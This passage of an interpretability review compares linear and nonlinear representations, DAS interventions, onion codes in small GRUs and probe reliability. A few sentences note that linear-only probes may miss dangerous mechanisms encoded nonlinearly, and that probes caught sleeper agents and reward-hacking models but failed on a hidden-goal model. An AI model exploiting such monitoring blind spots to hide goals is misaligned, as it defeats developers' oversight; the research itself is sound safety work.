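Removing the two dimensions that supposedly encode the carry reduced Llama's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that language models sometimes compensate for missing components, so this result alone can't show that the dimensions were unused. The researchers could also use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than 10, which have nothing to do with carrying.

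These results show that the successful linear intervention was not good evidence that Llama has a carry variable. Llama could still have one in a nonlinear form.

### Activations outside the normal range

An edit can also mislead by producing an activation that no real input would. Grant and colleagues give an example in which a class's activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that swapping coordinates between points in a shape will eventually produce a point outside it, unless the shape is a box whose sides line up with the axes.

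Suppose the next layer contains a unit that computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1.5). Inside the disc, h₁ + h₂ is at most about 1.41, so the unit always outputs zero. At (1, 1), it outputs 0.5. If this output pushes the network towards the answer the researcher predicted, the intervention will support the hypothesis through a unit that is inactive on real inputs.

Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. They built a small network where adding the average difference between two classes changed the decision through such a unit. When they moved the edited activation back into the range of real activations for the target class, the unit switched off and the decision no longer changed. They also built a case where an edit had the expected effect in one context but led to a completely different answer in another, so testing an intervention in one context may not reveal the problem.

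Moving activations outside their normal range isn't always a problem. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, a combination of values that never occurs naturally makes no difference as long as the signs are right. An unusual activation might also undermine a claim about how the next layer performs the calculation without undermining one about which direction controls the output.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues keep edited activations close to real ones during DAS. Suppose an edit should leave one variable at u and another at w. They average the activations from real inputs that have those values and penalise the edited activation for its distance from this average. The total loss is

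L = L_DAS + εL_CL

where L_CL is the penalty and ε sets its weight. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to normal without reducing IIA. In an artificial classification task, using the penalty alone cut a measure of their distance from real activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 99% in both cases. The resulting map also transferred better to classes outside its training set. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller deviations reduce the risk of hidden pathways but don't eliminate it.

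This remedy may not catch parasite features. In the example with "the man" and "the woman", the edited activation was (1, 1), which is what the model would have for "the women". That activation is normal, but changing only the subject's gender would never produce it. Earlier critics of subspace interventions described illusions that depend on a direction that is inactive on real inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat those illusions as a special case of parasite features, which can also use directions that are active in normal operation.

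### Controls for nonlinear interventions

Running the same search on an untrained network shows how much of the score the map can produce by itself. This control should be routine for nonlinear maps. It is also useful for linear ones, since some earlier studies scored above chance on random models with DAS. But it won't detect most parasite features, because they connect directions that a model learns in training.

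Testing on new inputs is only as strong as the difference between the training and test sets. The map for a random Pythia model passed on new sentences with familiar names but failed on new names. By this standard, the RevNet's result on the trained 410-million-parameter model is much better evidence than the 100% result on random models. It still doesn't establish a nonlinear code, because the linear map also did reasonably well on the new names. A parasite feature could also generalise in the same way, as the false link between gender and verb number did when it carried over to test sentences.

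Another control is to fit an intervention to the wrong labels. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, did this for every intervention it found with DAS, training a second one on the same sentence pairs with the labels reversed. If the method can produce the reversed behaviour just as well, its success with the correct labels is little evidence about the model. The study used linear DAS, but the control would be even more valuable with a nonlinear map, which has more freedom to fit nonsensical labels.

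Two other tests can help detect parasite features. The first is to remove the subspace, which should damage the behaviour if the model depends on it, although a backup mechanism can hide the damage. The second is to map the output across the subspace, which can show whether the direction that separates the inputs also controls the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues ran both tests on the carry variable, and both gave evidence against the model using it.

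A researcher can also avoid training the map on interventions. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) first fits a model of the activations in which each item in a sequence contributes a vector that depends on the item and its role, such as its position. It then uses this model to replace one item with another. These edits were almost perfectly accurate on several kinds of network trained to manipulate letters, including GRUs. The fitting didn't reward successful edits, so their success is evidence for the model. An onion code, in which position changes only the size of each item's vector, would also fit this model, so the result doesn't show which code those GRUs used.

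### Applying the controls to the onion edit

The onion edit on small GRUs is far more restricted than DAS with a RevNet. Csordás and colleagues chose its form after examining the update gates and before fitting it. But they trained its token vectors and scales to make the edits succeed, so it had more freedom than a method that fits only the activations.

The edit adds a vector to the activation that depends only on the position, the old token and the new token. With nine positions and 30 tokens, there are at most 9 × 30 × 29 = 7,830 different edits, but almost 20 trillion possible sequences of nine tokens. So unlike φ⁻¹ in the proof, the edit can't store a separate answer for each sequence.

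This restriction also makes success on an untrained GRU very unlikely. An edit counts as correct only if the entire output sequence is right, and the GRU has to produce all the unchanged tokens by itself. If the new token is the same as the old one, the edit is zero, so a GRU that can't repeat a sequence would still give its ordinary, wrong output. A RevNet could rearrange the whole activation to get the right output.

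Csordás and colleagues tested the edit on control networks trained without feedback. These networks are a more demanding comparison than random networks because they could repeat sequences. At 64 channels, the edit succeeded less than half as often on the controls as on the original networks. A method that could fit anything would have done well on both.

Parasite features are a smaller concern here too, because the researcher specifies which token to remove. The edit doesn't have to read anything from the activation, so it can't connect an unrelated reading direction to an output. For the same reason, it tests only how the network uses the stored tokens.

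The case would be stronger if the edit also worked on combinations of token and position that were left out when fitting it. Under the onion hypothesis, a token has the same vector at every position, so a vector learned from the token's appearances elsewhere in the sequence should work at the missing position without further training.

Another test would check whether the edited activations are normal. If the edit changes the third token from d to k, a researcher can run the GRU on the same sequence with k in third place and compare the two activations. A close match would be strong evidence against a hidden pathway. Few interventions on language models allow such an exact comparison, because changing one concept in a sentence usually changes other things too.

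## In what sense each representation is nonlinear

Researchers have called the Othello board, the weekday circle and the onion code nonlinear, but each violates a different assumption. The linear probes for the Othello board were trained on the wrong labels. The weekday circle needs two dimensions, but regression onto a single number allows only one. The onion code uses the length of a vector to store a token's position, which most definitions of linearity don't allow. Whether these representations count as nonlinear therefore depends on the definition, and at least four are in use.

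### Four meanings of "linear"

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which made the linear representation hypothesis popular, calls a representation linear if every feature has its own direction. The activation is then a sum

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

where each w is a feature's direction and each x is how strongly that feature is present. The paper notes that the answer depends on what one takes the features to be.

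*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the hypothesis more loosely, giving each feature a linear subspace. Each feature contributes a vector ρv, where v is a unit vector in the feature's subspace and ρ is a nonnegative number that measures how strongly the feature is present. The direction of v can then encode a value, such as which day it is.

Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, defined linearity by two mathematical properties and did not require features to be one-dimensional. The first, composition as addition, means that the activation for several features together is the sum of their separate vectors. The second, intensity as scaling, means that changing a feature's strength changes only the length of its vector. Every point of a multidimensional feature therefore lies on a ray from the origin along which the meaning stays the same,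 so the meaning can change only if the angle does. Olah thought that most interpretability work could adapt easily to multidimensional features, but that a failure of mathematical linearity would reopen basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights.

These three definitions concern how a network writes a feature into an activation h. Linear accessibility is about reading the feature back, and requires each feature to have a probe direction b such that b·h is within a small error ε of the feature's true value x. Olah considered adding a condition like this to his definition but wasn't confident that it belonged there.

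*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong sense in which a feature can be "readable". The weak sense requires only that a hyperplane can separate activations where the feature is present from those where it is absent, while the strong sense requires that a linear function recover the feature's value with small error. Later layers can use features that are readable in the strong sense much more easily. In the earlier onion example with two tokens, +1 and −1, a threshold at 0 always identifies the first token, but the best linear estimate of its value can be off by 0.4.

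In their survey of the hypothesis, Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity should always name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. They also distinguish whether a network forms a representation, which probes test, from whether the network uses it, which interventions test. The distinction is helpful, but their formal definition of use applies only to features that a linear probe can read, so it can't describe the small GRUs, which use something no linear probe can find.

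### Linear reading takes more dimensions

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that linear accessibility is a separate requirement from linear representation and requires more dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* had treated linear accessibility as a consequence of linear representation.

Suppose a network has m possible features, of which at most k are present at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to encode all the features linearly and recover them exactly. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If a linear probe has to read every feature, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and the network needs at least about k² log(m/k)/log k. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the dimensions required when any decoding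 method is allowed, and nearly quadruples them when the probe must be linear.

The number of dimensions needed grows with k² because features interfere with each other. With more features than dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles, so each probe picks up a little of every other feature that is present. In the worst case, all k of these errors have the same sign, so each must be smaller than ε/k to keep the total below ε. Fitting m directions into a space so that no two overlap by more than μ takes about (log m)/μ² dimensions. Setting μ to ε/k gives about k² (log m)/ε² dimensions.

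On most inputs, some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel and their total grows with √k instead of k. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, uses this to show that about k log m dimensions are enough if linear reading only has to succeed with high probability on any given set of features, not on every possible set.

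The difference is large in practice. Take a million yes/no features with random directions, and allow an error of up to 0.5, the most that still distinguishes yes from no. With no noise, the two proofs guarantee linear reading at these sizes:

| Features present at once | Dimensions, every possible combination | Dimensions, a given combination with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,500 | 610 |
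| 10 | 22,100 | 1,530 |
| 26 | 149,400 | 3,980 |

The figures come from 4k² ln(m)/ε² and 2k ln(2m/δ)/ε², where δ is the probability of failure. Mistral 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, enough to guarantee a correct reading of any 4 features out of a million, or of a typical set of 26. Fewer dimensions might be enough. A trained network also doesn't have to use random directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that interference can help when features tend to occur together. For example, the presence of "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas".

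A bias and a ReLU don't overcome the worst-case limit, because if a neuron's output separates inputs with a feature from those without it, a threshold on the neuron's linear input would also separate them. Decoding in several steps can do better. Vompa points out that standard sparse autoencoders read features in one step, whereas transformers can decode in several. A language model could therefore pack features more densely than standard sparse autoencoders can read, though no one has observed this.

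The direction for reading a feature can also differ from the direction for writing it. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). The probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) read the two features perfectly, but the "cat" probe is 45 degrees from the vector that "cat" adds. In higher dimensions, the two directions can be nearly perpendicular. An edit along a probe's direction can therefore fail even when the code is linear in every sense and the probe is perfect.

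### Applying the definitions

The answers depend on the feature as well as the network, so the table names both:

| Feature | One direction each | One subspace each | Addition and scaling | Linear reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello square: black, white or empty | No | No | No | No |
| Othello square: mine, yours or empty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Day of the week, on the circle | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
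| Number, on Fourier features | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Token at each position, in an onion code | No | No | Addition only | First position only |

The two Othello rows describe the same activations and differ only in their labels. When the label is the disc's owner, the representation meets all four definitions, although discs barely test intensity as scaling because they are either present or absent.

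The weekday circle fails only the strictest definition. The evidence also fits both of Olah's conditions fairly well. Gupta and colleagues found that context mostly shifts all seven days together, as adding other features would. Engels and colleagues found that the circle's radius grows with how active the feature is, and Gupta and colleagues found that the activation moved towards the centre as the day in their sentences became less certain. In both experiments, the angle represented the day, with something like its strength represented by the distance from the centre.

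Even the one failure depends on treating "which day" as a single feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trained an autoencoder to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of text. By design, each word was a separate yes/no feature with its own direction. With 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months still formed a circle, because some months tend to appear together in text more than others. So a network can arrange the months in a circle and still exactly satisfy the original definition of a linear representation.

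Olah suggested using continuity to choose between the two descriptions. If the representation of "midnight on Tuesday" lay between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a single multidimensional feature. Gupta and colleagues looked for such intermediate points in Llama 3.1 8B and didn't find them. By this standard, Llama's weekdays are better described as seven features that share a plane.

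Composition as addition means that the vectors of different features add when the features occur together. For numbers, it doesn't require the code for 6 plus the code for 8 to equal the code for 14, so the nonlinear step in adding angles doesn't violate this condition. The table entry is "mostly" because Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix also has a straight-line part, whose length encodes the size of the number rather than how strongly the number is present.

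The table has no row for the untrained language models. Edits to those models succeeded because of the alignment map, so they don't identify a stored feature that any of these definitions could apply to.

### The onion code

In the toy onion network, the sequence (a, b, c) produces h = a + 0.4b + 0.16c, a weighted sum with one vector per position. The code that Csordás and colleagues fitted to the trained GRUs has the same form. All the difficulty is in recovering the tokens from the activations.

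The toy code even satisfies the formula for linear representation in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. If each combination of a token and a position is a separate yes/no feature, there are 30 × 9 = 270 features, and "b in second position" contributes 0.4b. The activation is then exactly the sum of the vectors of the features present. The paper mentions onion codes as an alternative to the linear hypothesis, but only its requirement of linear accessibility excludes them, not its definition of linear representation.

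The code violates Olah's requirement that scaling a feature's vector represent the feature's intensity. "a in first position" contributes a, and "a in second position" contributes 0.4a, so shrinking the first vector to 40% of its length represents a different fact instead of a weaker presence of the same one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also describes the layers as marking different classes rather than degrees of intensity. The code also fails the definition that requires one direction per feature, because nine features, differing only in length, share each direction.

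Linear probes also fail on the onion code, and interference is not the cause. Adding dimensions fixes failures caused by interference, but the earlier proof shows that linear probes fail on a pure onion code in any number of dimensions.

There is a serious objection to calling this nonlinear. Relabelling rescued the linear view of Othello, and it works on the toy onion code too. Instead of asking which token is in each position, ask for each token's total weight. The sequence (a, b, b) gives

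h = a + 0.4b + 0.16b = a + 0.56b

so a has weight 1, b has weight 0.56 and every other token has weight 0. If the token vectors are at right angles, a linear probe reads all 30 weights exactly. Nothing is lost, because with a scale factor below 0.5 each weight can come from only one set of positions, and 0.56 can only mean second and third. The label isn't artificial either, because the output layer itself picks the token with the largest weight. With weights as its features, the toy code meets all four definitions.

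So the code is linear in the weights and nonlinear in the positions. "Nonlinear" still seems right, because the task is stated in terms of positions and relabelling doesn't answer the original question. In Othello, one multiplication converts a disc's owner to its colour, but recovering "second and third" from 0.56 still requires peeling, which means checking each position's share in turn and subtracting it. The relabelling argument applies only to the toy network. The trained GRUs may have a different scale in each channel, and Csordás and colleagues didn't report a probe for weights, so it isn't known how well one would work.

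Peeling resembles matching pursuit, a standard decoding method that finds the feature that stands out most, subtracts it and repeats. Vompa found that this kind of decoder suits language-model activations, in which the strengths of the features present fall off steeply. That doesn't show that language models use onion codes, because a steep fall in strength could also mean that a few features matter a lot and the rest matter little, which is consistent with intensity as scaling.

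### One curve or ten features

The choice between several one-dimensional features and one multidimensional feature is clearer when the value varies along a scale. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits. Its input is a list of tokens that doesn't include their lengths.

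The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and its top six principal components captured 95% of the variance. A linear probe trained after layer 1 still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own would look like strong evidence for a single direction.

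The two results are compatible because a probe with a high R² can still make errors that matter. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about five characters. Probes that treated the 150 counts as separate classes also had a typical error of five, so some of this imprecision probably comes from the model's own estimate. The linear probe succeeded even though the code isn't a line, which is the reverse of the usual problem, where a linear probe fails on a nonlinear code.

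Gurnee and colleagues describe the code for the character count in two ways. One is as a single curve in a six-dimensional subspace, with the count as the distance along it. The other is as ten features from a sparse dictionary of 10 million. Each feature was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges became wider as the count increased. Two or three features were active at a time, and their relative strengths gave the position between them. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

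Interventions provide evidence that the model uses the subspace, but they don't distinguish between the two descriptions. Removing the subspace in an early layer greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In a prompt where the true count was 42, the researchers subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for another, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Editing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

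The curve makes the next step of the computation easier to understand. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the character count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match is then strongest just before the line is full. A single direction wouldn't allow this, because the product of two numbers on a line keeps growing and doesn't peak where they match. The same operation becomes a long list of separate interactions when it is described using ten features for the count and another family for the width. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax". They found the curve through the features and don't claim that the features are wrong.

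By the definitions above, the character count is like the weekday circle. It needs more than one dimension, but it lies in a linear subspace and linear probes can read it. The case for treating the count as one feature is stronger, though, because it is continuous, with 150 counts along the curve and only ten dictionary features.

### Checks for a failed probe and a successful edit

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They had started with regressions onto a single number. They had also probed for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width, and hadn't expected to find the line width only at the line breaks themselves. All of these are mistakes in the question put to the probe, and similar mistakes explain several of the earlier cases. When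 a linear probe fails and an edit works, the cheapest explanations should therefore come first:

1. **Change the labels.** Look for the quantities that the computation needs, which may not be the ones a person would name. This resolved Othello.
2. **Add target dimensions.** Replace a single number with a sine and cosine, or with one score per value. This is enough for days and months.
3. **Score each position separately.** Exact-match scores can hide partial success.
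4. **Imitate the network's own readout.** If a decoder that follows the network's steps succeeds where simpler probes fail, the information is there and its format is the obstacle.
5. **Try linear subspace swaps.** If a swap changes one variable and leaves the others alone, a nonlinear edit that also works is no evidence of a nonlinear code.
6. **Run the edit on untrained controls.** If it works there as well, it says little about what the network learned.

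The order assumes a simple edit. If the edit depends on a flexible nonlinear map, the untrained control should come first, because there may be nothing to explain until the edit passes that control.

The 64-channel GRU is the best candidate for a nonlinear code, so it should be checked against the list. Csordás and colleagues tried pairs of tokens as labels as well as single tokens, but they used pairs only in their swaps, and no one has tried a probe for token weights. The target dimensions aren't the problem, because the linear probe had a separate output for each of the 30 tokens at each of the nine positions. The probe's results aren't broken down by position, but a breakdown probably wouldn't change the conclusion about later tokens.

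The remaining checks are more decisive. The onion probe, which imitates the network's readout, recovered the sequence, and linear swaps almost never worked. There is no result for an untrained GRU, but the networks trained without feedback are a stricter control, and the onion edit did much worse on them. The code at 64 channels, though still additive, is therefore nonlinear in two senses: a linear probe can't read most positions, and magnitude stands for position.

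At 128 channels, the same checks are inconclusive. The linear probe scored 0.31 and an MLP probe 0.55, while swaps of token pairs worked 54% of the time. A GRU decoder that received no feedback reached 0.86, compared with 0.25 at 64 channels. A decoder can therefore read most of the sequence without peeling, though a linear probe often can't. The network may keep some positions in separate subspaces and pack the others into shared ones, or it may mix the two codes throughout. Csordás and colleagues' averages over whole sequences can't distinguish these possibilities, but scores for each position could.

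## Whether linear methods should remain the default

Linear methods eventually worked in most cases so far, but they missed nearly everything stored in the 64-channel GRUs. Some interpretability researchers want to keep assuming linear representations until the assumption fails, while others worry that tools built on the assumption can't reveal when it fails.

The assumption that representations are linear is now very common. Lee and colleagues counted 16 papers that had used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2023 and 612 by the end of 2025. In a sample of papers they sorted by how each used the hypothesis, almost 40 relied on it to justify a method, 11 reported supporting examples, and 6 reported counterexamples. The results of the papers that relied on it are still valid as observations, but researchers who never tried a nonlinear method can't know whether it would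 have found more.

### The case against a linear default

Csordás and colleagues warn that the field is converging on methods that can find only linear codes. This matters most for safety. If a developer uses these methods to search a model for a dangerous mechanism before releasing it, the search will find nothing whether the mechanism is absent or encoded nonlinearly.

Their own counterexample comes only from their smallest networks. They argue that very large networks solving very complex tasks may also develop nonlinear codes. That is possible, but their experiments don't test it.

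Lewis Smith's criticism is broader. He objects to the strong feature hypothesis, which assumes that everything a network computes with has its own direction and that a person can understand each direction in isolation. If both assumptions were true, researchers could list all of a network's features and check whether any were dangerous.

Smith argues that such a list could leave out much of how the network works. Some variables might resemble the counter in a program's loop, which matters to the calculation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. Other knowledge may not have a variable at all. When a chess program picks a move after searching 200 moves ahead, no single variable stores the reason for the choice, which depends on the whole search. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls such knowledge tacit. A system could also pursue a goal tacitly, as bacteria do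 when they behave in ways that help them reproduce without representing reproduction anywhere.

Smith concludes that finding linear features can show that a network represents something worrying, but that a catalogue of them can't rule out anything else worrying. This seems right, though linearity is only part of the reason. Nonlinear probes would also miss tacit knowledge, because they still look for a variable that holds the answer.

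In the discussion of Smith's essay, one reader pointed out that existing techniques can't distinguish a false linear hypothesis from a true one whose directions people can't interpret. Smith replied that a structure that had a clear function but didn't fit the hypothesis would count against it. Another reader thought that the MLPs in a transformer were such structures, and that researchers should presume nonlinearity until someone shows otherwise.

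A third reader defended directions by arguing that if a network has to decide between two options, some boundary separates them in activation space, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary is the one that matters. This works if the boundary is flat. In the pure onion code, no flat boundary separates the possible second tokens, and the network can choose between them only after removing the first token.

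### The case for a linear default

Linear probes take little compute, and fitting one is a standard regression problem with no network to design. Wang and colleagues describe linear probing as one of the simplest and most widely used ways to extract concepts from language models. The review *Telling FIBS* (2026) lists cases from safety research in which simple probes caught sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger, and in which probes detected models cheating on coding tasks. It also lists a case in which probes were ineffective on a model with a hidden goal.

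Some researchers also expect linear representations because of how networks are built. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that networks rely heavily on linear maps, which can handle features stored as directions with little distortion. Transformers seem especially suited to such features because each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream.

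*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that this addition guarantees very little. A late activation is the sum of all the earlier layers' outputs, but changing one output also changes the later ones, and not in proportion. Suppose a layer receives a number h and adds max(0, h − 2) to it. Starting from h = 1, an edit of 0.5 changes the result by 0.5, but an edit of 2 changes it by 3. Adding a vector to an activation may still work well in practice, and residual connections may even make codes that allow this easier to learn. The note argues that researchers must judge linear methods by their results, because the architecture doesn't guarantee that they will work.

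Mathematical results don't settle whether linear methods should remain the default either. According to Lee and colleagues, the main proofs that training favours linear representations apply only to a model's last layer, but probes and edits usually work best in the middle layers. Nobody has explained why the methods work best in layers the proofs don't cover.

A better argument for linearity is that it limits what a causal test can find. If any invertible map is allowed, almost any algorithm matches almost any network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that even a very complicated map provides control over a network in principle, but they argue that a good explanation should also predict the network's behavior on untested inputs.

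Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers. If the model has a general procedure for comparing numbers, that procedure should still work when the prices are in Turkish lira instead of dollars. A map that only memorised the right edits for dollar prices wouldn't help predict the model's behaviour on lira prices. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on such variations. They expect the right restriction on maps to differ between kinds of system and task, and don't conclude that maps must always be linear.

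### Looking for a nonlinear variable in a language model

Geiger, Harding and Icard also wrote that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. A revised version of their paper that cites work from 2026 still includes this sentence. Geiger co-wrote the onion paper, so he knew of the alternatives.

The linear findings they list include work on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness and syntax. But they point out that all of this research assumed linear maps could find any representation present. Researchers who search only for linear codes will not find nonlinear ones, so the lack of counterexamples is weaker evidence for linearity than the length of the list suggests.

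Lee and colleagues' survey classifies the circles for days and the spirals for numbers as nonlinear representations, but both lie in linear subspaces, so they contradict only the one-dimensional version of the linear representation hypothesis. The survey also cites relations for which researchers found no linear code, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, but failing to find a linear code doesn't show that a nonlinear one exists.

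*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* proposes that an activation's direction mostly controls where attention goes, while its magnitude affects how strongly later layers process it. The paper calls this a working hypothesis and warns that it may not apply to models such as Llama, which use a different kind of normalisation called RMSNorm. The paper also doesn't identify a variable that researchers can swap between inputs.

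The closest candidate is in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026). Kim changed whether two chat models refused requests by editing their activations through a learned nonlinear map. The edit largely failed when the same training procedure could use only linear maps. The nonlinear map is a flexible invertible network trained on interventions, the same general kind that reached perfect scores on random language models. It worked mainly in the middle layers, which suggests that it can't fit just anything, but Kim didn't report a test on an untrained model. Established linear methods also had about the same effect on refusals, although they edited many more activations. The result is therefore compatible with a nonlinear code for refusal but doesn't establish one.

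More tests of this kind are likely. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition to locate causal variables in language models, describes a version of DAS with an added MLP and a simpler nonlinear variant. For now, Geiger, Harding and Icard's assessment seems to hold.

### Three claims about linearity

Arguments about the default often run together three claims: that networks encode features linearly, that researchers should test for a linear code first, and that only linear maps should count as explanations. The cases affect each claim differently:

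| Case | Networks encode features linearly | Test for a linear code first | Accept only linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board | Supports, with relative labels | Supports | Little bearing |
| Day, month and number circles | Supports, if features can have several dimensions | Supports | Little bearing |
| Calendar sums in Llama | Supports | Supports | Little bearing |
| 64-channel GRUs | Counterexample | Compatible | Counts against |
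| Untrained language models | No bearing | No bearing | Supports some limit |
| False carry variable in Llama | No bearing | Calls for follow-up tests | Shows that linearity isn't enough |

The small GRUs are a counterexample to the claim that every network encodes every feature linearly. Whether the claim holds for pretrained language models is still an open question. Lee and colleagues complain that the weaker claim, that some features are linear, is almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant.

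Testing for a linear code first makes sense even if some codes are nonlinear, as long as linear codes are common and researchers notice when a linear test fails. Csordás and colleagues worked this way, proposing the onion code only after two linear hypotheses had failed. In the calendar experiments, Feucht and colleagues found the variables they were looking for in linear subspaces, so a more complicated search would have gained them little.

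The claim that researchers should accept only linear maps is the hardest to defend. The results on untrained language models show that the maps need some limit, but not that they must be linear. The onion edit is nonlinear, yet it is about as restricted as a rotation and did much worse on control networks. The false carry variable in Llama, however, came from a linear map. How much freedom a map has and whether it passes controls are better guides to whether to accept it than whether it is linear.

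Linear methods should stay the default first test, but explanations should not have to be linear. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* similarly recommends keeping linear analyses and adding other methods where they fail, although it calls the strong linear representation hypothesis almost certainly false for transformers.

### Probes that predict a variable but can't change it

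Even when a network uses a linear code, a linear probe can find the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) compares directions from three methods. Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the probe weights that minimize squared error. Ridge regression does the same but adds a penalty, λ, for large weights. DAS chooses the direction along which edits have the intended effect, regardless of how well it predicts.

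The researchers tested the methods on two networks. The first was a small transformer trained on sequences generated by a process with three hidden states. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track the probability of each state, so they could calculate the correct output after any edit. The second was Llama-2-7B, which they gave 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They trained probes to predict the birth year from the layer 8 activation at the end of the name.

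To test a direction in Llama, they copied the activation's component along it from one person's prompt to another's. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade should move to the first person's. For ridge regression, they tried a range of penalties and kept the one that worked best under intervention. Lower errors are better:

| Network | Method | Prediction error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
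|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | OLS | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The OLS probes predicted best, but edits along their directions did almost nothing. In Llama, their intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. Ridge regression and DAS roughly halved that error.

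The reason is how regression sets its weights. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight is

w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the component's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance and n is the number of examples. OLS sets λ to 0, so a component that hardly varies can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target has a variance of 1. The network uses a component with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target. Another component is unrelated to the target and has a variance of only 0.000001, but chance typically gives it a sample covariance of about 0.00001 with the target. OLS assigns the useful component a weight of 0.5 and the unrelated one a weight of about 10.

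The unrelated component varies so little that it typically changes the prediction by only 0.01, so the probe still predicts well. But the probe's direction is 87 degrees from the useful one, and a swap along it moves the useful component by only about 0.25% of the intended amount. With λ = 10, the weights become 0.50 and 0.01, and the probe's direction nearly matches the useful one.

Testing the probe on new data doesn't always reveal this. In Llama it did, because the OLS probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on new prompts, while the ridge probe's error hardly changed. In the small transformer, the OLS probe predicted held-out sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe, but its edits still had no effect.

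Emneby and colleagues also checked whether the OLS directions were individually useless but effective in combination. They ran DAS within the 100 components with the largest OLS weights in Llama and found no direction that changed the output.

The study tested only one large language model, and even the best directions gave only partial control over it. The researchers chose the ridge penalty based on how well interventions worked, so someone who has only a probe can't use the same procedure. The theory applies to probes that predict numbers, but most probes are classifiers.

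The small transformer uses a linear plane that the OLS probe missed. A researcher with only that probe would see that the network contains the variable and that a linear edit doesn't change it, and might wrongly conclude that the network uses a nonlinear code. A failed linear edit is therefore better evidence of a nonlinear code when DAS chose the subspace, as it did for the GRUs.

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) raises a related doubt about features from sparse autoencoders. It compares two generations of an image model and finds that many features learned from one model's activations have no close match in the other's. Features learned from centroids, which describe the function a network computes, matched much better. The paper concludes that many of the unmatched features are spurious. That conclusion may be premature, because two networks could represent the same features in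 different coordinates.

### A direction that reverses during a conversation

A direction that works well in one context can also mean the opposite in another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this in Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions with known answers and showed the model each question twice, once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No". They then trained a regularised linear probe on the activation at the reply to tell factual answers from false ones.

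Their measure was the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the false one, summed over all questions. A positive total means the probe separates the answers correctly, and a negative total means it reverses them.

The researchers told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and included two examples of wrong answers. The total became negative, even on questions the probe hadn't seen. The probe might therefore have learned which answer the context called for instead of which was true. To rule this out, they retrained it on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, and found a direction for factuality that worked in both cases. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, no single direction for disc colour worked for both players' turns.

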